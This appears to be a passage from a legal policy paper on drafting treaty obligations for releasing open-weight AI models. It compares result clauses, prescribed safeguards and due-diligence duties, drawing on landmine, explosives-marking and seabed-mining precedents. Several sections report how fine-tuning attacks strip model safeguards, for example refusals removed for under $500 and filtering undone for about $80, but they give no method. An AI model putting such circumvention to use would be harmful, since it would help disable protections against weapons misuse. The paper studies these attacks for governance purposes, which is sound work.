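The final articles of 2001 omit the distinction. Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's origin or character. The Commission's commentary, *State responsibility* (2001), accepts that the distinction may help to establish when a breach occurred, but attaches no direct consequences to it. The commentary illustrates this with *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), in which Italy tried a man in his absence without actually notifying him, then gave him no chance to contest the conviction. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, yet decided the case by examining what more Italy could have done.

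Courts still use the terms "obligation of conduct" and "obligation of result", mostly to explain that a state owes conduct. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) reports that the International Court of Justice classed many climate duties as obligations of conduct in its 2025 advisory opinion, and added that neither type is more onerous than the other. Sharma (2024) finds a similar approach in two earlier climate rulings, which held that a state is responsible if it fails to take appropriate measures, but not merely because it misses an emissions target. Mayer (2018), in *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, defends obligations of conduct partly because nobody can predict what compliance with stricter ones would cost.

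Calling the duty an "obligation of result" would therefore settle little in a dispute over a released model. The drafters would have to specify what outcome the state owes, when that outcome will be judged, and whether the state's efforts count.

### Three result clauses

Three versions of the clause seem worth comparing.

- The absolute clause: *No party shall allow the release of a covered model that anyone can convert.*
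- The event clause: *If anyone converts a covered model released from a party's territory, that party is in breach, whatever it did to prevent the conversion.*
- The budget clause: *No party shall allow the release of a covered model unless the model resists conversion by an attacker with the attack budget stated in the annex.*

A state breaches the absolute clause on the day it releases a convertible model, even if nobody ever tries to convert it. A complaining state can prove the breach by converting the model once in its own laboratory. The releasing state can never prove that its model cannot be converted, because even a thousand failed attacks do not show that the next one will fail. A method discovered in 2030 could show that a model released in 2027 was convertible all along.

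The absolute clause is impossible to satisfy if read literally. With enough data and computing power, a converter could overwrite all the weights of any model, even an untrained one, which amounts to training a new model. A sensible tribunal would probably ask whether converting the released model took fewer resources than training one from scratch. Even that standard is far more demanding than anything researchers have tested. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with only about one token for every 1,800 used in training.

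Under the event clause, a breach depends on whether someone converts the model, and that person may be a stranger acting abroad years after its release. Two states could release models that are equally easy to convert, and only the state whose model was converted would be in breach. If an army converted a model in secret, the releasing state would still appear compliant. A hostile government could also convert a rival's model just to put the rival in breach, so the clause would need an exception for conversions by the complaining state.

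Without the words "whatever it did to prevent the conversion", a tribunal would probably read the event clause as an obligation of conduct. According to *State responsibility*, lawyers usually interpret a duty to prevent an event as a duty of best efforts, under which the state must take all reasonable or necessary measures but does not guarantee that the event will not occur. Writing "ensure" instead of "prevent" would not help much, because in 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted a state's responsibility "to ensure" as a duty to do its utmost.

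The budget clause is still an obligation of result, because the developer's diligence is irrelevant if the model fails the test. Since the weights are public, any party can repeat the test. If an attacker with a larger budget later converts the model, the releasing state is not in breach. The clause's strictness depends on the annex, because a defence such as Booster can withstand a weak attack but fail against a stronger one. A very small budget would make the clause nearly worthless, while a budget equal to the cost of training a comparable model would make it about as strict as a sensible reading of the absolute clause.

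All three clauses have to work mainly by deterrence, because a state can do little to repair a breach. International law requires a state to stop a continuing breach, but *State responsibility* gives an example that closely fits released weights. If a state promised to prevent the publication of certain information, its breach does not necessarily continue after publication, since by then "the whole point of the obligation is defeated". The releasing state might owe compensation, but it could not recover the copies.

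### How the absolute clause becomes a release ban

The main argument about the absolute clause has three premises:

1. The treaty forbids the release of any covered model that someone can convert.
2. No known safeguard makes a capable open-weight model impossible to convert.
3. A state can always comply by preventing the release.

A state that means to comply must therefore prevent the release of capable open-weight models, so the clause effectively bans their release even though it mentions only conversion.

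A government could challenge premise 1 by disputing the reading of the clause. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to interpret a treaty in good faith and in the light of its object and purpose. The government could then argue that a treaty about safeguards presupposes that companies will release some models, so "can convert" must mean "can convert with reasonable effort". This argument is reasonable, especially if the preamble praises open research. But a tribunal that accepted it would be setting an attack budget after the event, and the parties would do better to set one themselves in the treaty.

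The scope of premise 1 also depends on which purposes are prohibited. If the list contained only biological weapons, a state could allow the release of a model that was too weak to help develop them even after fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded roughly this about gpt-oss, so its release might have been lawful. If the list included military question-answering, even the Llama model behind ChatBIT would be banned. Depending on the list, the ban could cover a few frontier models or nearly every useful one.

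Premise 2 rests on the test results so far, and for the literal clause it also follows from the converter's control over the weights. No future safeguard could remove that control, so the literal clause would be a permanent ban. Under the budget clause, the ban would lift automatically once a safeguard passed the test. This seems the best reason to prefer the budget clause, and it also gives developers a reason to fund research on safeguards.

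Premise 3 is sound for a planned release by a known company. The state can require a licence, refuse it, and prosecute a company that publishes anyway. Domestic law may limit these powers. American courts have in some cases treated source code as protected speech, and a developer might claim the same protection for weights. But under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so the state would still be in breach if its courts struck down the licensing rule.

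However, a state may be unable to stop a thief or a disgruntled employee from posting a model's weights. It also cannot withhold models that were released before the treaty. Those models are not a problem under the absolute clause, since a state cannot breach an obligation that did not bind it when it acted. But the event clause would need an express exemption for them, because no state could prevent their conversion.

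Under the event clause, a state that allows the release of a new model risks a breach, because it can do almost nothing afterwards to stop a conversion. The only safe course is to forbid the release. A less cautious state might allow it, calculating that nobody will convert the model or that, if someone does, no one will find out.

An absolute clause is a bad way to bring about a ban on release, even if supporters of a ban may be right that nobody should release a dangerous model when no safeguard holds. Legislators could ratify the clause believing that it only required better engineering. When they discovered that it closed down their open-weight industry, their government would be under strong pressure to declare a weak safeguard adequate. If the treaty instead stated the ban openly, with the condition for lifting it, legislators would at least argue about the ban before ratifying it.

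### Why impossibility would probably not excuse the state

Suppose a state allows a company to release a model with the best safeguard available, and a laboratory abroad converts the model within a week. The state might argue that nobody could have built a better safeguard.

Article 61 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw from a treaty that has become impossible to perform, but only if the cause is the permanent disappearance or destruction of an object indispensable for its execution. The International Law Commission had in mind cases such as an island sinking or a river drying up. A perfect safeguard has never existed, so the lack of one does not meet this condition.

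At the conference that adopted the Convention, states chose to keep Article 61 narrow and declined to extend it to serious financial difficulties. The International Court of Justice relied on this history in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, when it rejected Hungary's plea of impossibility. The Court also observed that if the joint project was no longer possible, this was originally because Hungary had not carried out most of its share of the works. In any case, Article 61 frees a state from a treaty only for the future, so it would not excuse a release that had already happened.

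*Force majeure* can excuse a particular breach while the treaty stays in force. Article 23 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. A government that allows a release will struggle to meet any of these conditions. Nobody forced it to give permission, and researchers have been publishing ways to break safeguards for years. Above all, it could have performed the obligation by refusing the release.

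Tribunals have interpreted impossibility strictly. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France had promised New Zealand that it would keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years, but removed them early. The tribunal rejected France's plea of *force majeure* because the test is "absolute and material impossibility", and a heavier burden is not enough. Losing the commercial benefits of open-weight models would be a heavier burden, so it would not excuse a state from its promise under this test.

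A state also loses the excuse if it has assumed the risk. A state that signed an absolute clause after this research was published would appear to have done so. But *State responsibility* requires the assumption of risk to be unequivocal, so careful drafters would add a sentence in which each party accepts the risk that safeguards will fail.

The state has its best case for pleading force majeure when the weights are stolen. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a company might count as an irresistible force even if everyone expected it to try, since Article 23 requires either an irresistible force or an unforeseen event. The plea would still fail if the state's own neglect had brought about the theft, so the tribunal would have to judge the state's conduct by asking how well it had made the company guard its weights.

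### The landmine standard

At least one treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical results for a dangerous technology. The amended text, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), which also covers booby-traps, has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties.

The Protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. To meet the second limit, each mine needs a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs down. If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in only 1% of those, since

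0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months.

One mine that still works after a year does not prove a breach, because the limits apply to how the mines are "designed and constructed". Engineers can check a design by testing a sample. If they lay about 3,000 mines and none works after 120 days, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 mines of that design would still work, because at a rate of exactly one in 1,000, a sample that size would have no working mines only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

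The Protocol also contains an exception that would carry over well to AI models. An army may use hand-laid mines that don't meet the limits if it marks, fences and monitors the area, and either clears the mines before it leaves or hands the area to forces that accept these duties. The exception doesn't cover mines scattered from a distance, presumably because an army can't fence an area that it reaches only by artillery. A model offered online is a little like a fenced minefield, since the developer can watch its users and withdraw it, while released weights are closer to scattered mines. A result clause could likewise let a company offer a model online even if the model failed the standard for release.

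The Protocol's transition period would be too long for AI models. Parties could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines made before the Protocol entered into force. OpenAI published its first GPT model only in 2018, so a similar delay would be longer than the GPT series has existed.

### Why copies of a model fail together

A failure rate makes sense for mines if they fail independently. The Protocol does not state this assumption, and a batch of faulty batteries would violate it. But in general, a failed back-up in one mine does not make the others more dangerous.

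Copies of a model are identical, so a method that removes the safeguard from one copy works on all of them. A rule that no more than one copy in 1,000 may fail would therefore be close to meaningless.

Mines also fail by accident, whereas people trying to convert a model look for ways to make its safeguard fail. The safeguard weakens as attackers learn and computing power gets cheaper, while a mine becomes safer as its battery drains.

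Suppose that 500 people attack a released model independently, and that each has a 1% chance of converting it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. On average, five of them will succeed. If those five keep their results to themselves, only 1% of the 500 copies fail, which would easily meet a 10% limit like the one for mines. If just one of them posts the converted model, all 500 people have it. The same safeguard then has a 99.3% chance of failing for everyone. To bring that chance down to 10%, the developer would have to cut each attacker's chance to about one in 4,700.

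The calculation depends heavily on the attackers being independent, but real attackers work on the same file, often with the same tools. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether any workable method exists, the attackers will nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, and the chance of at least one success stays close to 1%. The 99.3% figure suits a safeguard with known weaknesses, where success depends on each attacker's data, settings and luck. Current safeguards look more like this second case. PATCHER's success, for example, varied greatly with the attack data.

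The argument also depends on someone sharing the converted model. Hobbyists and criminals often do, but an army has good reason to keep it secret. If only armies converted models, one army's success wouldn't give the others a converted model, much as one mine's failure doesn't make other mines fail. A safeguard that stopped 99% of armies would then be worth having. Since anyone can download a released model, a treaty can't assume that only armies will convert it.

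A numerical standard for models should therefore set the minimum effort a successful conversion must take, not the share of copies or attackers that may succeed. The budget clause sets such a standard, so one successful attack within the stated budget proves a breach, however many others failed.

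## Prescribed measures: requiring listed safeguards whether or not they succeed

A treaty could also list the steps a developer must take before release. A state would then comply by making its developers take those steps, even if someone later converted the model. This is an obligation of conduct in Ago's sense, and the most determinate kind a treaty can impose. A tribunal would have to decide whether the developer took the listed steps and whether the state made it do so, but not how well the safeguard worked or how careful a reasonable government would have been.

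### A sample annex

The main text could be a single sentence: *Each party shall take the necessary and effective measures to prevent the release of any covered model whose developer has not taken the steps in the annex.* A duty merely to "require" the steps would be weaker, since a government could satisfy it with a law that nobody enforced. The annex could then read:

1. *Filtering.* Before training, the developer removes from the training data everything that the filter in Schedule A marks as hazardous.
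2. *Tamper resistance.* The developer applies one method from Schedule B, at the settings given there, to every set of weights it releases.
3. *Testing.* The developer attacks the finished model with the attacks and attack budgets in Schedule C, and sends the results to the national authority at least 30 days before release.
4. *Records.* For ten years, the developer keeps the filter's logs, the training settings, the test results and a digital fingerprint of every data file.

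Schedule A has to specify the filtering program, its list of key terms and the score above which it rejects a document. If step 1 said only "remove hazardous biology", every developer could decide for itself what was hazardous. A developer completes the step by running the program over all its training data, including data added late in training, and discarding whatever the program flags. It has then complied even if the model still learns the subject, perhaps from a Russian paper that a filter built on English terms missed. Casper and colleagues list the many languages of internet text among the difficulties of filtering at scale.

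Protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, allow a sharper definition. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) sorts viral proteins into nested groups. The widest contains all viral proteins and their close relatives, and narrower ones contain proteins from viruses that infect humans, from pathogens of concern, and from influenza A alone. Because the groups mostly follow labels in public databases, two laboratories told to remove the same group would remove nearly the same entries. Developers now exclude different data. The training data for the biological model Evo 2 leave out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms with a cell nucleus), while the data for another model, ESM3-open, leave out a large set of viral proteins.

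A developer could comply with step 2 by running TAR with λ_TR, its weight on tamper resistance, set close to zero, which would change almost nothing. Schedule B would therefore have to fix λ_TR, the length of the simulated attacks and the data used in them, although values that suit a model with 8 billion parameters may damage a larger one.

A developer completes step 3 once the authority has the results, however bad they are. If bad results blocked the release, the annex would contain a withholding rule, which is a different obligation. Step 4 is complete when the files would let an outsider repeat the other three steps. Such files would improve on current practice, since Casper and colleagues note that developers' published documentation often omits how much data they filtered. Whether the files prove that the developer took the steps is a question of verification.

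### The plastic explosives convention

The closest precedent is the *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), kept by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2010), in an entry of the same title, traces the convention to the destruction of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, and reports that it had 143 parties by April 2010.

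Plastic explosives are hard to detect because they give off very little vapour. The convention covers soft explosives whose main ingredient has a vapour pressure below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25°C, about a billionth of normal air pressure. It requires manufacturers to mix in a substance that is easier to detect. According to the treaty database LegaCarta, dogs and commercially available trace detectors can pick up these substances.

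The Technical Annex lists three permitted agents and the minimum share of each by mass: 0.2% for ethylene glycol dinitrate, 0.5% for para-mononitrotoluene and 1.0% for the compound DMNB. A one-kilogram block marked with DMNB must therefore contain at least ten grams of it, spread evenly. If an explosive's ordinary recipe already includes enough of a listed agent, the explosive counts as marked. Compliance doesn't depend on the manufacturer's intentions or on what happens to the explosive after it leaves the factory.

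Each party must take "necessary and effective measures" to prevent the manufacture of unmarked explosives on its territory and their movement across its borders. Within three years of joining, a party must see that private holders have used up, marked, destroyed or disabled their existing unmarked stocks. It has fifteen years to do the same with stocks held by its army and police. Explosives already built into shells, mines and other military devices need no marking, nor do those in devices made during the first three years.

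Much of this would suit AI models. The duty falls on the producer at the last moment when anyone controls the product, and the numbers are in an annex that parties can change without renegotiating the treaty. The convention also could not enter into force until 35 states had joined, at least five of them producers of plastic explosives. A similar condition would prevent a treaty on released models from entering into force when its only members are states that only download them. It might also delay the treaty, since the explosives convention took more than seven years to enter into force.

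Data filtering is harder to verify than the marking of plastic explosives. A chemist can measure the DMNB in a sample from a finished block of explosive, but no comparable measurement of a model's weights shows which documents the developer left out of training. A test may show that the model lacks some knowledge, but that could be because the developer filtered the data or because the model is weak.

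The larger difference is that the marking agent only helps people find a bomb before it is used, usually at an airport, and the explosive still works. Converting a model involves no such checkpoint, because an army can fine-tune and run the model on its own machines. The nearest equivalent of the agent would be a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks on output can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. A conversion safeguard must prevent the use itself, which is harder, so a treaty that copied the convention's form would not have the same prospects of success.

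The rules on old stocks have almost no counterpart for AI models. An army's stock of unmarked explosives shrinks as the army uses or destroys them. Copies of a model don't get used up, so an AI treaty could set deadlines only for models that developers still hold.

### Best available techniques

The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts long-lasting poisons such as certain pesticides, shows how a treaty can require good techniques without listing them. Some of these poisons, including dioxins, form unintentionally when a facility burns waste or smelts metal. The facility's operator is in a similar position to an AI developer who wants a generally capable model and gets dangerous knowledge along with it.

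Under the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020), each party must require "best available techniques" for new waste incinerators and several other kinds of plant within four years of joining. The treaty defines these as "the most effective and advanced stage in the development of activities", as far as particular techniques are practically suitable for limiting releases. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if the operator can obtain it and it exists on a scale that the industry can use under economically and technically viable conditions, considering costs and advantages. An annex adds that the concept "is not aimed at the prescription of any specific technique or technology".

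For AI models in 2026, this definition would probably select data filtering for biological weapons, since it is cheap and has held up better than other methods. A developer could still argue that O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on models much smaller than frontier models. TAR is probably too expensive and damaging to count as available. No technique exists for targeting or operational planning, so the clause would require nothing there, though its text would not make this clear.

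The clause keeps up with research better than a fixed list, because a better method becomes obligatory once it is available. But a state that wants to know its current duty has to argue about what "available" means. The Stockholm parties try to narrow the argument with written guidance, which a party "should take into consideration" but need not follow. *Review and update of the guidelines and guidance on best available techniques*, a page of the convention's secretariat, describes how experts nominated by parties and others revise the guidance under a work plan. The experts met in Geneva in November 2025, according to the secretariat's notice *Expert meeting on Best Available Techniques and Best Environmental Practices*.

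The time taken to produce guidance varies a great deal. UNEP's *Guidance on Best Available Techniques and Best Environmental Practices Relevant to UV-328* appeared in January 2025 for a chemical that the parties had listed in 2023. The guidance on cleaning up contaminated sites took nine years, according to IPEN, a campaign network whose advisers helped to write it. Even the quicker of the two would be slow for AI. Enforcement has been slower still. The treaty, in force since 2004, required the parties to set up a procedure for non-compliance "as soon as practicable", but the compliance committee first met in November 2025, according to the secretariat's *News Features* page.

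### Complying with a measure that fails

The most serious objection to any list is that a state can comply perfectly with a measure that everyone knows to be ineffective. For example, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. About $80 of rented chip time restored the lost performance, even in the largest model. A developer that filtered its data this way would have complied fully with step 1, although a student could have undone the filtering.

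Filtering may also have little effect even before anyone tampers with the model. The researchers tested how well their largest model ranked mutations by their effect, using a correlation that equals 1 when the model's ranking matches the laboratory's. Removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A schedule that listed influenza might therefore appear strict but have almost no effect, at least on this task.

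Defenders of a list can reply that it need not stop everyone. On the main measure, recovery took roughly three to six times as much computation for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the one with 650 million. That is encouraging, but even a hundredfold increase on $80 comes to only $8,000. A better reply is that some dangerous data is hard to collect, and O'Brien and colleagues also rest their hopes on this obstacle. Anyone can download viral protein sequences, but texts on weapons are harder to collect. Step 1 is therefore most useful where the dangerous material is scarce, and the experts who write Schedule A could choose its subjects accordingly.

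Step 3 would expose the failure, but the developer could still lawfully release the model 30 days later. The authority would hold a file showing that the safeguard broke after, say, 200 fine-tuning steps, which would help only with the next version of the annex.

The objection is strongest against step 2. Governments could present a listed method as proof that a model was safe, and buyers and legislators might believe them. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Rewarding developers merely for using a listed method would strengthen that incentive. One remedy is to list a method in Schedule B only after it has withstood a stated attack budget in tests by people who did not invent it. By that standard, Schedule B might be empty today. Legislators could at least see from an empty schedule that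 step 2 offers no protection yet, which listing TAR would obscure.

### Lost usefulness and better methods

Listed safeguards can also make a model worse for everyone, as TAR did in tests by Hossain and colleagues. Filtering does less damage, but it still makes the model worse for some users. When Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, about a third as much. On non-viral proteins, the two gained almost exactly the same amount. The loss therefore falls on virologists, including those who work on vaccines, and would hardly affect other biologists.

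The explosives convention exempts limited quantities of unmarked explosive for authorised research, training in detection and forensic work. An AI treaty could likewise let a developer offer an unfiltered model to approved laboratories through an online service, without handing over the weights.

If drafters shortened the list enough to spare all such users, it would probably protect very little. Casper and colleagues conclude from current work that filtering builds more durable safeguards when it removes whole scientific or engineering domains, but not when it removes only niche topics.

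A fixed list may also discourage better methods. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, which the developer can remove before release. The technique requires training the model on hazardous data, so a developer that used it would breach step 1 even if the released model resisted tampering better than a filtered one. Casper and colleagues think companies already have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards, and a list that made new safeguards unlawful would weaken those incentives further.

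The obvious repair is an equivalence clause: *A developer may replace a listed step with another method that performs at least as well in the Schedule C tests.* Similarly, the Stockholm Convention lets a party use release limits or performance standards to fulfil its commitments on best available techniques. But an AI developer has to choose its method before an expensive training run, and the tests come afterwards. A trial on a small model would reduce the risk of choosing a method that later fails the tests, but some risk would remain because safeguards can behave differently at different sizes. In the study of protein models, for example, the effect of filtering grew with scale.

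### Amending the list in time

Both conventions let parties change an annex without every state ratifying the change. Under the explosives convention, ICAO's Council appoints 15 to 19 experts, nominated by the parties, to three-year terms on a commission that reviews the technology and recommends amendments. If the experts cannot agree, a two-thirds majority can decide. The Council sends the proposal to the parties, who have 90 days to comment, and may then put it forward for adoption. Unless five or more parties object in writing within another 90 days, the amendment enters into force 180 days later. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance because parties that do not object are treated as consenting.

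ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention* records two such amendments. One removed an agent from the list in March 2002, and the other raised the minimum for DMNB from 0.1% to the current 1.0% in December 2005. The procedure can therefore correct a weak standard, but it did so slowly in this case. For the seven and a half years before the increase, a manufacturer who added only 0.1% was in full compliance.

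On the ordinary timetable, the three waiting periods alone add up to 360 days. If experts had recommended TAR as soon as it appeared in August 2024, the annex would have started to require it around August 2025, the month O'Brien and colleagues published the comparison that left it out. An AI treaty would need shorter periods, perhaps 30 days for comments, 30 for objections and 60 before entry into force. It could also let the commission suspend a method as soon as outsiders break it, since removing a failed method doesn't require developers to build anything new.

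Quick amendments are a problem for filtering, because a developer would have to restart training if Schedule A changed halfway through a run. The Stockholm Convention treats a plant as new under an amendment only if construction begins at least a year after the amendment takes effect for that party. Similarly, step 1 could follow the schedule in force when training began, and steps 2 and 3 could follow the schedule in force on the day of release.

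Tacit acceptance also lets states opt out of changes. An amendment to the explosives annex does not bind a party that objected, even if there were too few objections to block it. With AI, one objecting state could be home to half the leading developers. The Stockholm Convention gives states even more freedom. After its parties adopt a change to the lists of chemicals, by a three-fourths vote if necessary, each has a year to reject it, and a state may declare on joining that no such change binds it until it ratifies. Parties have reason to opt out when their own laws lag behind. The European Commission (2003) proposed that it be required to reject any amendment that the Community had not implemented within the year, to avoid a breach. The lists still grow despite these opt-outs. The parties agreed to add three more pollutants in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report,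 28 April* (2025).

Choosing experts would be harder for AI than for explosives. ICAO's commissioners must have "direct and substantial experience" of making, detecting or researching explosives. Many people with comparable experience of frontier models work for the companies that would have to follow the list, or hope to sell safeguards to those companies. Academic and government researchers could fill some seats if they had enough computing power to test a method at full scale.

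Even a fast and independent commission could list only methods that exist. It could drop a broken safeguard within weeks and tighten a filter for virology every year, but it would have no safeguard to list in Schedule B for preventing an army from turning a released model into a planning assistant.

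## Due diligence: the care a state must take when safeguards are weak

A treaty can also simply require a state to take care. The legal standard is *due diligence*, meaning what a reasonable state would do given the risk, its knowledge and its means. This duty would apply even if there were no safeguards to list in an annex, because a government can still have a model tested, warn other states or delay the release. But the treaty's text does not specify exactly what a government must do. International courts have had to work that out in disputes over subjects as different as genocide and river pollution.

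### Genocide and pulp mills

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), which concerned the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, but did not find that Serbia had committed it or been complicit in it. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) gives the vote on the breach as twelve to three.

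According to paragraph 430 of the judgment, a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. It is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. How much it must do depends largely on its influence over the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia had strong political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb leaders, and it knew of the danger.

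Under the same paragraph, a state that did nothing cannot escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. A government that allowed a careless release therefore could not simply answer that a determined army would have broken any safeguard. Under paragraph 431, the duty to act begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it.

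*Pulp Mills* (2010), a case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, shows what care means when a private company creates the risk. Under paragraph 197, a state must adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor public and private operators. Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had fallen short of this standard or that a mill had polluted the river, but it proved that Uruguay had authorised the mills without giving the notice their treaty required. A missed notice is much easier to prove than a lack of care, which is a good reason to include specific procedural steps in a treaty on released models.

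### A standard that rises with risk

Companies that mine the seabed beyond national waters need a state to sponsor them, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that they follow the rules. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted this phrase in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). In paragraph 112, the chamber found it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, but also unsatisfactory to excuse the state merely because the company's conduct is not its own. The sponsor must therefore make its best efforts to secure compliance.

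Paragraph 117 explains why no court can give a fixed list of those efforts. Measures that were once careful enough may become inadequate as scientific knowledge grows, and riskier activities require more care. Under paragraph 131, a sponsor must also take precautions when the evidence is incomplete but there are plausible signs of danger. A government that relied on refusal training in early 2023 might have had a fair excuse, but doing so would be hard to defend after several years of published attacks on refusals.

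Two climate opinions have since made the standard stricter. In 2024 ITLOS called for "stringent" diligence over greenhouse gas emissions because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea. The International Court of Justice also applied a stringent standard in its 2025 opinion. According to Verfassungsblog, that opinion also found that states must actively seek out scientific information and that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction.

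The closest parallel between climate change and released weights is irreversibility, but the evidence on safeguards is much less settled than the evidence on climate. The International Court of Justice could treat the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. A tribunal asking how well a model's safeguards should have held up would have a few dozen papers, many of them by researchers assessing methods they invented.

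### When carelessness becomes a breach

Under Article 14(3) of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The Court relied on this rule in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. If the massacre had not happened, Serbia would not have breached its duty to prevent genocide, even if it had done nothing to prevent it.

This timing would badly weaken a treaty that said only that parties must "take all appropriate measures to prevent conversion". A government could allow a release without examining the model and would not be in breach until somebody converted it, perhaps in secret.

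Drafters can avoid this by making the precautions obligatory in themselves. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along a border river without first assessing its environmental impact. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm, but the duty to assess did not depend on harm. A clause on released models could work the same way:

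*Before a covered model is released from its territory, each party shall assess with due diligence whether the model can be converted. It shall take all appropriate measures to prevent conversion.*

A state that skips the assessment breaches the first sentence on the day of release. Article 14(3) would still apply to the second sentence, so a state that assessed the model but ignored the results would breach that sentence only after a conversion. Drafters could close this gap by adding a duty to act on the results before release.

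### The liability gap

Suppose a government takes every reasonable precaution, a company publishes its model, and criminals convert the model and cause $2 billion of damage. If the company has $50 million, the victims cannot recover most of their loss from it. They cannot recover it from the government either, because the government has breached no obligation.

The chamber identified the same gap in its 2011 seabed opinion. The International Seabed Authority had asked how far a state is liable when a contractor it sponsors causes harm, a question that Anton, Makgill and Payne discuss in *Seabed Mining*. The chamber answered that the sponsoring state is not liable if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures. Some damage may therefore go uncompensated when the contractor cannot pay in full (paragraph 203). The chamber found that the law of the sea does not allow the sponsoring state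 to be held liable for the rest, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

A fund would suit released models if the developers paid into it, perhaps in proportion to the capability of what they publish. Compulsory insurance is another possibility, although insurers may be unwilling to cover a pandemic. Parties could also require payment regardless of fault. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, however careful the state was. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. States would probably resist such a rule for AI because the harm from a released model, unlike that from a falling satellite, depends on what strangers choose to do with it.

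Victims may also go uncompensated when the state *was* careless. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court ordered no compensation for the failure to prevent genocide, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that proper efforts would have averted the massacre (paragraph 462). With a released model, compensation would depend on what the state should have done. If due care required refusing the release, a refusal would have prevented the conversion of that model unless someone stole the weights. But if due care required only a better safeguard, the state could argue that the attackers would have broken that too, or would have converted another public model instead. The treaty should therefore specify what a complaining state has to prove. Otherwise, states will be able to use the weakness of safeguards as a defence against paying compensation.

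### No general duty to be careful

A basic objection to building on these cases is that international law contains no general duty of due diligence. A court must first find a specific rule, such as the duty to prevent genocide, and then ask how much care that rule requires. In paragraph 429 of its 2007 judgment, the Court expressly declined to set a standard for every treaty that includes a duty to prevent, because the content of that duty varies with the treaty's wording and the acts to be prevented. As Verfassungsblog explains, the 2025 climate opinion likewise treats due diligence as a standard for judging how a state performs another obligation.

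Customary law may already impose a duty of care on states in some cases. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which mines off Albania damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That principle might cover a government that lets a gang convert models in its capital. It fits an ordinary release much less well, because publishing a civilian model violates nobody's rights and the conversion usually happens outside the state's territory.

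The objection therefore seems right, so the treaty has to create the duty itself. The text must state what the parties are to prevent and when the duty begins. It should also specify how strict the standard is, because a tribunal would not be obliged to apply the "stringent" standard of the climate opinions to AI. A tribunal would probably still look to the cases when interpreting ordinary phrases such as "all appropriate measures".

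### A company about to publish

Suppose a company in a prosperous, middle-sized state plans to publish a highly capable model in 60 days. As trained, the model refuses to help with biological weapons. The company's engineers removed the refusals in an afternoon for less than $500, and the altered model did better on biology tests than any model already public. Nobody had filtered biology out of the training data. The company has told the government only the launch date.

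The severity of the possible harm calls for a high standard of care, since an engineered pandemic could kill people in every country. In its 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities, the International Law Commission defined risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The government therefore cannot ignore the model just because very few people would try to make a weapon with it.

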